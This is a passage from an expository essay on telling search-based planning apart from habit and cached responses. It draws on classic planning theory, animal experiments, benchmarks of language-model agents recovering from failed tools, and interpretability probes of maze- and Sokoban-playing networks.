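Ginsberg's count is a reason to test agents in many different situations. An agent that has seen 10,000 patterns of the 20 doors has seen less than 1% of the possible patterns. If it then succeeds on patterns chosen at random, it can't be looking up what it did last time. But the tester has to make sure the right move varies between patterns. If the building has only three useful routes, an agent that tries them in a fixed order will do well on patterns it has never seen.

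Success in varied situations does not show that an agent searches. The five rooms have five doors, which can be open or closed in 32 patterns, and 10 of these leave an open route from S to the food in G. The cached-value agent stores five numbers and looks only one move ahead, yet it reaches the food in all 10. Its lack of search shows only in 14 of the other 22 patterns, where it sets out for food it cannot reach while the searcher stays put. In the remaining eight, both agents are locked in S.

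Ginsberg's critics also pointed out that almost all possible plans are arbitrary lists of actions with no pattern, which nobody would want to build. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) replied that an agent can store one reaction for a whole class of situations, and that a larger store is worth having if it makes responses faster. Ginsberg had also used the example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* answered with Blockhead, a program that solved this problem efficiently without a universal plan, and argued that agents often do not need plans at all.

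The two sides were closer than this suggests. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished tables that cover every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning. He objected to the complete tables. He had already accepted that an agent could prepare for all likely contingencies, as long as it could replan when something unlikely happened.

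Ginsberg also suggested that doing better with more mental effort is another sign of thinking. This is easier to test than the size of a table. Extra time before the first move should help a searcher in a difficult building, but it makes no difference to an agent that looks up an answer or follows the strongest cue. In the three-stage task described earlier, students with more time planned further ahead.

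### Small, fast or complete

Jonsson and Bäckström made the argument about size more precise in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996). They proved that, for some planning problems, no universal plan can be small, quick to use and certain to reach the goal whenever it is reachable, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their proof translated hard logical puzzles into planning problems, so that such a plan would also have solved the puzzles quickly.

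The task becomes easy if we give up either low storage or speed. A huge decision tree can hold the right move for every state and still give an answer quickly. An agent can also run a planner in every state, carry out the first step of the plan and then plan again, which takes little storage but can be very slow. Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan requires one fixed action for every situation, regardless of how the agent chooses it. Both agents therefore satisfy the definition, though only the second one searches.

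The second method also has a problem, which Jonsson and Bäckström illustrate with a small artificial example. An everyday version is a person who wants to leave a room with a light switch that makes no difference to leaving. When the light is on, her planner produces "switch it off, then leave". When it is off, it produces "switch it on, then leave". Either plan works if she completes it, but if she makes a new plan after every step, she flicks the switch forever. A planner that always found the shortest plan would avoid this. An agent that plans before every move can therefore repeat itself endlessly, so endless repetition does not prove that an agent is acting from habit.

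### Is it easier to patch an old plan?

Nebel and Koehler proved that adapting an old plan, as when a driver changes only the blocked part of a route, is not in general easier than planning from scratch. The old plan may be useless for the new problem, in which case adapting it amounts to starting over. For hard planning problems, adapting the old plan guarantees no saving even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact.

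Adapting an existing plan can be harder than making a new one. A traveller who has booked hotels along a route that is now closed could reach her destination by any open road. But if she wants to keep as many bookings as possible, she can't just take the first route that works. Nebel and Koehler identified problems for which a planner can quickly produce a new plan, but finding out how much of the old one it can keep is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known.

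An agent with many old plans also has to find a suitable one. Nebel and Koehler tested a program called SPA on block-stacking tasks. When SPA reused a nine-block plan for an eight-block task, matching the old blocks to the new ones took longer than adapting the plan. In their easiest set of tasks, matching and adapting together never took longer than making a new plan. They also point out that manufacturers save a good deal of work by reusing plans, because similar products need similar steps.

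These theorems concern the worst cases, so we can't use them to estimate how much effort a particular rat or driver saves. They do give us reason not to judge the amount of planning by how much of the route changed, since a detour that keeps most of the old route may have taken more search than a completely new route.

### A stored route and a planned one

In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) compared stored routes with planning in a simulation. Every day an agent had to get from its home to food on a 15-by-15 grid, where barriers filled about 30 per cent of the squares. Each night about a tenth of the barriers moved. The agent could see only the four squares next to it. It tracked its position by counting its own moves, and 2 per cent of these went wrong.

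One agent remembered the last move it had made in each square and repeated it the next day. Another remembered where it had seen barriers and food, drew up a likely map and planned a path on it. When it met an unexpected barrier, it planned again. A third had no memory of earlier days but could smell which moves would bring it closer to the food. All three explored the squares they had visited least that day when their main method failed. The average numbers of steps to the food were:

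| Agent | Barriers move and some moves go wrong | Nothing changes and no moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats yesterday's route | 209 | 39 |
| Follows the smell | 99 | 70 |
| Remembers, maps and plans | 80 | 18 |

An agent that only explored needed 250 steps in the changing world, so a stored route was not much better than starting afresh each day. The planner did best on average, but on a typical day it took 35 steps and the smell-following agent took 33, so an observer who counted steps could easily have confused them. The smell-following agent also had information the planner lacked, because it could smell the food.

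Both agents stored their routes as a list giving one move for each square. The first agent had copied its list from the previous day's moves, and the planner had worked its list out from a map. Both then followed their lists by looking up each move. When a barrier was in the way, only the planner could produce a new list. On a typical day it planned once if nothing had changed, three times if barriers had moved, and five or six times if some of its moves also went wrong.

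The planner depended on accurate predictions. As more of its moves went wrong, it increasingly misjudged where it was and put barriers in the wrong places on its map. Once enough moves went wrong, an agent that combined smell with random moves did better. In another version, the food alternated between two corners. A planner that remembered only the previous day needed 178 steps on average, because it kept planning a route to the wrong corner. With two days of memory, it needed 28. An observer might have thought the planner with one day of memory was acting out of habit, although it searched for a path every morning.

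### Joining facts learned separately

Some philosophers look for the difference in what an agent knows. David Papineau's essay *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) opens with an ordinary piece of planning. Papineau needs a haircut, the local barber will want to talk about philosophy, the train to the barber in Camden will be crowded, and the weather is good. He has to combine these separate facts to conclude that he should put on his shoes, have breakfast and walk to Camden.

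In *Human Minds*, Papineau asks whether only humans can do this. He imagines an ape that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators when threatened. If a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground, the ape should shake a tree. But only hunger has ever prompted it to shake trees, so the two habits by themselves will not lead it to do so. Papineau first hypothesized that animals never get past this limit, and so never choose an action for the sake of an outcome unless they or their ancestors have already got that outcome from that action.

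Papineau rejects the hypothesis because of Dickinson's experiment with rats. While hungry, the rats learned to pull a chain for sugar water, and they later found out that sugar water relieves thirst. When they were next thirsty, they pulled the chain, though they had never quenched their thirst that way. Dickinson thought that the rats had reasoned from two stored facts. Papineau agrees that they made an inference, but explains it by association. Training had made the rats want sugar water for itself and pull the chain whenever they wanted it. Drinking it when thirsty then made thirst arouse the same want. The ape could manage in a similar way if the sight of a predator made it want apples.

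Epstein's first pigeons do not clearly meet Papineau's standard, since pushing a box had already earned them grain, although in a different setting. Maier's rats are a better case, because they had previously climbed down from the table and crossed the floor only while exploring, and now they did so to get food. The pigeons trained with both food and water faced a stricter version of the test, because they had to push the box to get water, and they all failed at first.

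So recombination can meet the standard, and on Papineau's account of the rats it can do this without search. He also suggests that animals cannot learn what an action achieves by watching others. This matters for planning because an agent that could learn this way could plan with actions it had never performed. But Japanese quail copied another quail's pecking or stepping only if they had seen the action earn food, so this limit fails too. The quail also had to be hungry while they watched, which suggests that they may have learned through a simple form of reward learning.

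Camp and Shupe (2017), in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, set a higher standard. The agent must represent an intermediate state that does not yet exist and that it does not want for its own sake. The STRIPS planner meets this standard because it represents "box under banana, bird on floor" before anything has moved, and includes that state in its plan only for what it makes possible. The rats do not meet it if Papineau is right that they had come to want the sugar water itself.

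### Obstacles on an imagined path

People planning a route through a maze seem to represent such intermediate states, though they leave out much of the maze. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people start with a nearly empty mental model and imagine a path to the goal, checking the real scene at each imagined step. If the path runs into a wall, they add that wall to the model and plan again from there. They never add walls that their imagined paths do not touch.

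The rival theory is that people choose in advance which obstacles are worth representing. But working out exactly which obstacles matter would require planning with all of them first.

Chen and colleagues compared the theories using earlier experiments by Ho and others, in which people planned a route through a maze whose walls were mostly hidden until they moved the mouse over them. In two of these experiments, the just-in-time model's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the rival's predictions. When people could see the whole maze and then had to remember where the walls were, the two theories did almost equally well.

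A new experiment distinguished the two models more clearly. People predicted where a ball would land after falling through obstacles, and then tried to remember where the obstacles had been. Some obstacles were in the ball's path but made no difference to where it ended up. People remembered these well, although someone who represented only what mattered for the answer would have ignored them. Across all the obstacles tested, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and the rival model's at −0.65.

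The scenes in these experiments did not move and stayed available while people planned, so planning from memory or in a busy street may work differently. Still, in the model, people search much less thoroughly than the searcher in the five rooms, who had a complete map. If two routes look equally good, a person may never notice that the second is blocked, because she never imagined taking it. Her planning also resembles trial and error, since she imagines setting off, hits a wall and tries another way. When she does move, she may go straight to the goal, so an observer would see none of these imagined attempts.

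## What do language-model agents do when a route fails?

Many language-model agents write a line or more of reasoning before each action, so an observer can sometimes see one consider a route and drop it. But this reasoning may not reflect how the agent chooses its actions, so researchers mostly study recovery by causing a failure and recording what the agent does next.

### Taxi routes and a map that seemed to be missing

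Early results suggested that language models could not plan. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues used a test called CogEval to check whether these models have cognitive maps, meaning stored knowledge of how places or situations connect. Their paper, which *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites, was subtitled "No emergent planning".

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Given the start, the destination and the turns so far, each model had to predict the next turn. The most accurate model, trained on random rides, almost always chose a legal turn. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 74 per cent. When they forced the legal turn that the model rated lowest, the share fell to 51 per cent.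 They concluded that the model was far from having learned the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same model. They could recognise nearly all of Manhattan's intersections from the model's internal activity, and by editing that activity they could make the model act as if the taxi were next to its destination. The model also tracked the destination's direction. When they removed this signal, the turns stayed legal, but the model had great trouble reaching distant places.

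A single forced turn was not especially harmful. Repeated forced turns left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, which had almost never happened in training, and the model's signal for its position weakened. The model then made turns that would have been legal at some other intersection. Strengthening the signal made its turns legal more often.

The failed detours were therefore poor evidence that the model had no map, but its having one is little reason to think it searches for routes. Beckmann and colleagues describe it as favouring turns that are legal at the current intersection and point towards the destination. The simulated agent that could smell its food worked in much the same way, and it coped with moving barriers without ever comparing routes.

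### Functions that stop working

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether agents could find another way to answer a question when a tool failed. The agents had to answer 830 questions about the contents of databases by writing short programs that called ready-made functions. There were 4,450 functions, so an agent had to find the ones it needed with a lookup tool, which took a description and returned the closest matches.

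Each question had at least two solutions that shared no functions. In one, a single function gave the answer. In the other, the agent had to feed the output of one function into another. The experimenters could switch off the first relevant function the agent called, and always left another solution open. The error message was explicit: the function was unavailable and the agent should try a different one. The percentages of correct answers were:

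| Model | No failures | With failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1 | 35.3 |

Each model lost between 36 and 45 per cent of its correct answers. Larger models in the same family generally answered more questions, but they were no better at withstanding the failures.

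The agents mostly failed to find the functions they needed for a new route, and combining functions was a minor difficulty. In 53 to 66 per cent of the unsuccessful runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's lookups. The agent found one function of a chain without the other, or used them in the wrong order, in only 7 to 14 per cent. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 just the three functions that a question called for, disabling one lowered its performance only slightly.

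It is less clear whether a successful backup recombined learned routines. Wang and colleagues had made the functions for this test, so no model had used them before. An agent had only each function's documentation to work from, much as STRIPS has only an operator's lists of preconditions and effects. Epstein's pigeons, by contrast, had practised pushing for weeks. Using an unfamiliar function correctly from its description goes beyond a learned repertoire, and it could involve predicting what the function will return. But an agent could also pick a function because its description shared words with the question, and the scores do not distinguish these methods.

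Wang and colleagues also gave agents only irrelevant functions, so no route was left. Llama 3.3 often gave up early. Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of turns, like the cached-value agent that kept moving back and forth between S and B.

### Do newer models recover better?

Those models are now old, and Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering in any detail, because of the cost. Sun and colleagues, whose broken-tool test came up in the first section, included several later ones. They also asked each model for two kinds of plan: a complete one, written before any action, and the next one to three steps of a task already under way. The figures are percentages:

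| Model | Switched to the substitute tool | Did something else with another tool | Retried | Correct complete plans | Correct next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 | 19.5 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 36.5 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 80.1 |

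GPT-4o was about three times as likely to be right when it only had to choose the next steps, while GPT-5's two scores were nearly equal. To write a correct plan in advance, a model has to account for what each step will make available to later ones. An agent that searches needs the same ability, but a model can write one good plan without comparing it with any other.

The newer models were less reliable at recognising that no route was left. When Sun and colleagues removed a tool the task required, GPT-5 declined 75 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16 per cent.

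Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, observed far more retrying. They gave 12 models 1,106 tasks that contained faults such as timeouts, renamed data fields and contradictory sources but could still be solved. After the first failed call, the models tried the same tool again in 44 to 76 per cent of cases. These retries were not necessarily blind, because a second try was sometimes the right response in these tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues had supplied a substitute for the broken tool.

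How often a model retried had little to do with how many tasks it solved. The most accurate model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, retried often and solved 51 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched tools more often and solved 41 per cent.

The agents' main problem was working out what had gone wrong. Tian and colleagues took 200 of the tasks and, after a failure, gave five models either ten more rounds of interaction or a brief note about the fault. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while the note raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 52 per cent with the extra rounds and 84 per cent with the note.

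The models could have been searching even though extra rounds helped them little. Ginsberg suggested that extra effort should help an agent that thinks, but the searcher in the five rooms would gain little from more time if its map showed the wrong doors as locked. Once the models had the missing information, they could often find a way around the fault.

Some faults are hard to notice at all. Zhu and colleagues compared tools that returned an error message with tools that silently returned a wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. They then repeated the tests with a prompt that made the model aware of possible failures. These are the percentages of tasks that two of the models completed:

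| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same, with the warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Error message, passing | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, lasting | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Silent, passing | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Silent, lasting | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Without the warning, both models failed more than 90% of the time when the fault was silent. Spiers and Gilbert listed detecting a change as the first step for an animal at an obstructed path, and these agents often skipped it. The warning raised success with silent faults about fourfold or more, but did not help when all the tools worked. The models could evidently check a suspicious result, but usually did not unless prompted.

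### Ability and the use of it

Researchers disagree about how far recovery is a separate ability. Zhu and colleagues found that recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues found in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to fix. These results could both be true, because a high correlation means that models good at one test are good at the other, not that both skills improve at the same rate.

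A low score can also mean that a model has an ability and does not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

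In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by up to a tenth, so it should take several. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model measures a block when measuring is its only task. They then use those errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task.

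Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose model X measures well enough to average 16.2 centimetres, but its towers average only 15.6. Model Y is worse at measuring and could average only 15.5, which it does:

```
Model X: (15.6 − 15) / (16.2 − 15) = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5
Model Y: (15.5 − 15) / (15.5 − 15) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1
```

X builds the taller towers but achieves only half of the improvement that its ability allows. Y does as well as it can.

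Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1, meaning they did not fully use their abilities. The models often stopped measuring heights too soon when this was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

This ratio does not distinguish search from habit. In the five rooms, the cached-value agent would score 1 on Test 1 because it reaches the food by the shortest open route. Unlike a devaluation test, the ratio also does not show whether an agent would stop if the goal became worthless.

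Everitt and colleagues also tried to measure persistence. In one test, a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through the task, and the model can rebuild it or give up. They treat rebuilding as a natural sign of goal-directedness. They acknowledge that a related metric, the number of times a model measures a block, is ambiguous because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could reflect either care or a loop.

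### Where retries come from

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, found many retry loops, which they counted whenever an agent took the same action at least three times in a row. They tested four diffusion language models and two ordinary models of similar size in simulated households, science experiments and grid worlds. Ordinary language models write one word or piece of a word at a time, while diffusion models fill in many at once, which can make them faster. The agents wrote down a thought before each action.

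The diffusion models got into these loops far more often. They completed between 2 and 7.5 per cent of the tasks on average, while the two ordinary models completed 32 and 45 per cent. Lu and colleagues suspect that the diffusion models rely too heavily on the most recent text. That would fit Gumaan's finding that a model becomes more likely to repeat a failed call once the call's wording is in the transcript. Feedback from an ordinary model hardly helped, raising the success rate from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent in one test.

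In stronger models, the decision to retry can depend on wording that has nothing to do with the fault. A request that times out may still have gone through, so repeating it could carry out the action twice. Some services prevent this with a key that identifies the second request as a repeat of the first. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key".

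Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. But in a second experiment, where the agents had incomplete information about what a status check could guarantee, Terra retried less often when retrying was listed first. The order of the options changed the retry rate by 17 to 27 percentage points for Terra and the older GPT-5.4. Neither the goal nor the block had changed, so this difference was not adaptive replanning.

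Other retries come from the software around the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes several frameworks (programs that connect models to their tools) that add their own responses to failure. A plugin for Google's framework retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance for reflecting on the error. A count of an agent's repeated calls may therefore include retries that the framework was programmed to make.

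*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and failing tools lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. If faults come and go at random, an agent that always retries may look more adaptive than it is because a tool happens to recover. Chen and colleagues therefore fixed in advance whether the original tool would still work, the agent had to switch, or no route remained.

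They then gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a memory containing a list of substitute tools, rules for when to retry or stop, and a running record of how often tasks had recovered from each kind of error. On customer-service tasks with failing tools, its success rate rose from 20.1 to 36.9 per cent without further training. The list works like fallbacks and the record like cached values, so this gain did not require the model to search. Training the model to recover raised its success rate to 26.4 per cent without the memory during the test and to 40.8 per cent with it.

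### Can training teach a model to combine what it knows?

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers or actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model new skills or only makes it use existing ones more often. Recombination may fall in between, because a model could combine skills it already has to do something new.

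In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that models can gain new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones. They studied this with functions. For example, if *g* adds three to a number and *f* doubles it, a model that knows each function separately has to apply *f* to the result of *g* to find that *f*(*g*(4)) is 14. The ability carried over to a different task in which the model knew the individual skills but had never had reinforcement learning on combinations of them. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data produced neither result.

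The mathematics benchmark OMEGA, by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), gave a less favourable answer. It distinguishes three ways of going beyond the training problems:

| Kind of generalization | What the model practises | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Counting rectangles in an octagon | Counting them in a twelve-sided figure |
| Compositional | Finding common factors of whole numbers and, separately, roots of polynomials | Finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
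| Transformative | Counting possible words case by case | Counting all selections, then subtracting the impossible ones |

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. It improved substantially on somewhat harder problems of a familiar kind. On one of the separate skills, its accuracy rose nearly 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. But it improved little or not at all on most of the combined problems, and its accuracy on the transformative problems often stayed at zero.

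In one case training made the model perform worse. It solved 70 per cent of the transformative problems about matrices before practising the usual method, and 40 per cent afterwards. Thorndike's chickens similarly tended to ignore a shortcut after many trips along a detour.

Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "combining." In *f*(*g*(*x*)), a model can finish one step and pass the result to the next. OMEGA uses problems that a model could not solve by applying one skill after the other. A model might therefore learn to chain skills, as the pigeons chained pushing and climbing, and still fail when it has to merge two methods into one.

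*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) draws a similar distinction for programming, using a model that learned to write simulations of moving objects. The model passed 60 to 70 per cent of tests that combined features it had learned separately, such as a box that both rotates and moves, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. The paper attributes the success on combined features to the way program parts can be merged without new reasoning steps.

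The examples a model sees first also matter. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had the individual skills improved through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts only if it had already seen worked examples with two parts. The researchers note that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. *Composition-RL* (2026) fits the idea that models can extend a pattern of combining skills once they have learned it. After practice on two-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 per cent on three-part ones, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78 and 58 per cent.

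Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used puzzles in which a model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. The model reused partial calculations in combinations it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than a set of complete solutions. It did better when the work was split evenly between the parts than when one part contained a long chain of further steps.

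*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a model whose learned rules for rewriting symbols were all known, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this training, the model solved problems that the original model had rarely solved even with many more attempts. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make existing solutions more frequent.

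For an agent with tools, each of these skills corresponds to a single call, such as checking a calendar or finding a flight. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) argues that practising such calls separately may not be enough, because the agent also has to use the result of one call to decide on the next. Practice on whole tasks prepared models better for combining skills and also improved the individual skills. But whole-task practice makes recombination harder to identify, because the model may have already practised a sequence that looks new to an observer. Even when the sequence is new, the model may be following a general routine it learned for passing results from one step to the next, without comparing alternatives.

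Most of these training experiments used small models, so their lowest scores do not mark a limit for the strongest ones. But a stronger model's finished work alone may not show how the model arrived at it. For example, if a model reuses existing ideas in a research task and relies on its first attempt, it may have recombined familiar methods without search, or it may have compared several approaches before it began and then trusted its choice too much.

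## Can looking inside a model show whether it searched?

A planner can behave almost exactly like a good habit learner or a large lookup table, but only the planner works out where its actions will lead before it takes them. Researchers can record every number an artificial neural network computes while it chooses an action. They can look in those numbers for representations of the goal and the steps towards it, then test whether the represented steps affect what the agent does.

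### Probes and interventions

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and the numbers those layers compute are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read a fact, such as the position of the goal, from the activations. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations while the network is running to see whether its output also changes.

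A successful probe is weak evidence on its own, because the network may carry information that it never uses, or the probe may compute the plan itself. Suppose the cached-value agent's activations in the five rooms include which doors are locked. A probe trained on them could learn that the agent takes S→B→A→G whenever the door between S and A is locked, although the agent never looks beyond the next room. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes that see only the agent's surroundings. To find out whether the network uses the information, they have to change it. If they replace one plan in the activations with another and the agent carries out the new one, the network was using the plan.

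### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model received a text grid with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position. It reasoned, named one move, and then received the updated grid. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest.

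The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This rules out a fixed route or a strong preference for one direction, but the model could still be following a rule such as "step to an open square nearer the goal", which works just as well in a mirror image.

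Further grids contained a key. The figures are percentages of runs:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way and the key opens it | 100 | 100 |
| The key is useless because there is no door | 98.9 | 17 |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4 | 67.3 |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5 | – |

The model always succeeded when the task required the key, and nearly all its moves on the way were optimal. But its instructions were to fetch the key first if a door blocked its path, so it did not have to discover this sequence.

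When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Such moves made up less than 3 per cent of the total on average. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they stressed the need to pick up keys.

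So the model's moves depended on where the goal was, but a familiar object could also draw it aside. Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan made a similar error when he dragged a box to the bars of his cage, where height was no use. Neither error shows a failure to look ahead, because even a perfect searcher would fetch a useless key if it gave keys a small value of their own. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and is six moves away. A detour takes eight moves and reaches the key on the third. With the discount of 0.9 from the five rooms, the two routes are worth:

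```
Straight to the goal: 0.9⁶               = 0.53
By way of the key:    0.9⁸ + 0.9³ × key  = 0.43 + 0.73 × key
```

The detour is better if the key is worth more than about 0.14. The model might make this comparison, or the sight of the key might prompt a step towards it without one. Putting the key close to the model but behind a long wall could help distinguish these explanations. A model that searches would count the extra moves and leave the key alone, while one that responds to a simple cue might still move towards the wall.

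### What the probes found in GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to identify what each square contained from the model's activations just before the model began to reason. The probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, but it often missed walls. That is a serious gap for anyone looking for replanning, because finding a way round walls depends on knowing where they are.

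Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. The model may therefore have been heading sensibly for the goal using a faulty map. However, 86.9 per cent of its moves were optimal on the real grid and only 82.5 per cent on the recovered map, so it must have used information that the probe did not recover.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so its later predictions could not depend on its earlier ones. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5 per cent using those from after. For runs of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. With them, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline,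 though, because paths often continue in the same direction for several squares.

The map was also harder to read after the model had reasoned, and the first probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that after reasoning, the activations hold less about the surroundings and the longer route and more about the next move. The model could have written the longer route down in its reasoning, but in preliminary tests with part of the grid hidden, the written reasoning was also mostly about the next step. Both the model and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, went back over their own paths and headed for dead ends they had already seen.

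The interventions did not settle whether the model searched. The researchers took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. But copying every layer at the point where the model reads the grid is much like showing it the other grid, and doing so just before it answers is much like giving it the other answer, so neither isolates a plan. The researchers also used probes to find information about later moves, but we do not know whether the model used that information to choose the first move.

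### Changing a plan in a box-pushing game

Better evidence comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network, which carries activations from each step to the next. It had learned from reward alone, with no built-in simulator to try out moves.

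For every square, Bush and colleagues' probes predicted which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it, if at all. They did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some cases a longer route replaced a short one that would not work. The paths also adapted in examples where walls appeared or disappeared.

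When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the paths became more accurate, so the network passed Ginsberg's test of extra effort. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes could first read its plans well.

Bush and colleagues then intervened on levels with a short and a long solution. They changed the activations so that the network represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as its next direction. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level the long way. As a comparison, they made random changes of similar size:

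| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way (%) | After a random change (%) | Agent pushes a box the long way (%) | After a random change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In the examples the researchers show, they intervened only at the start of the long route, and the network's plan then changed to follow that route. This counts against the objection that marking the short route as unusable works like locking a door, which would also divert the cached-value agent.

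Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, in effect part of a map, and the network uses these connections to extend a path square by square. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. This is close to search as defined here, yet it came from a kind of training that usually produces cached values. Knowing how an agent was trained is therefore not enough to tell whether it searches.

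### Chess moves that a network finds and then drops

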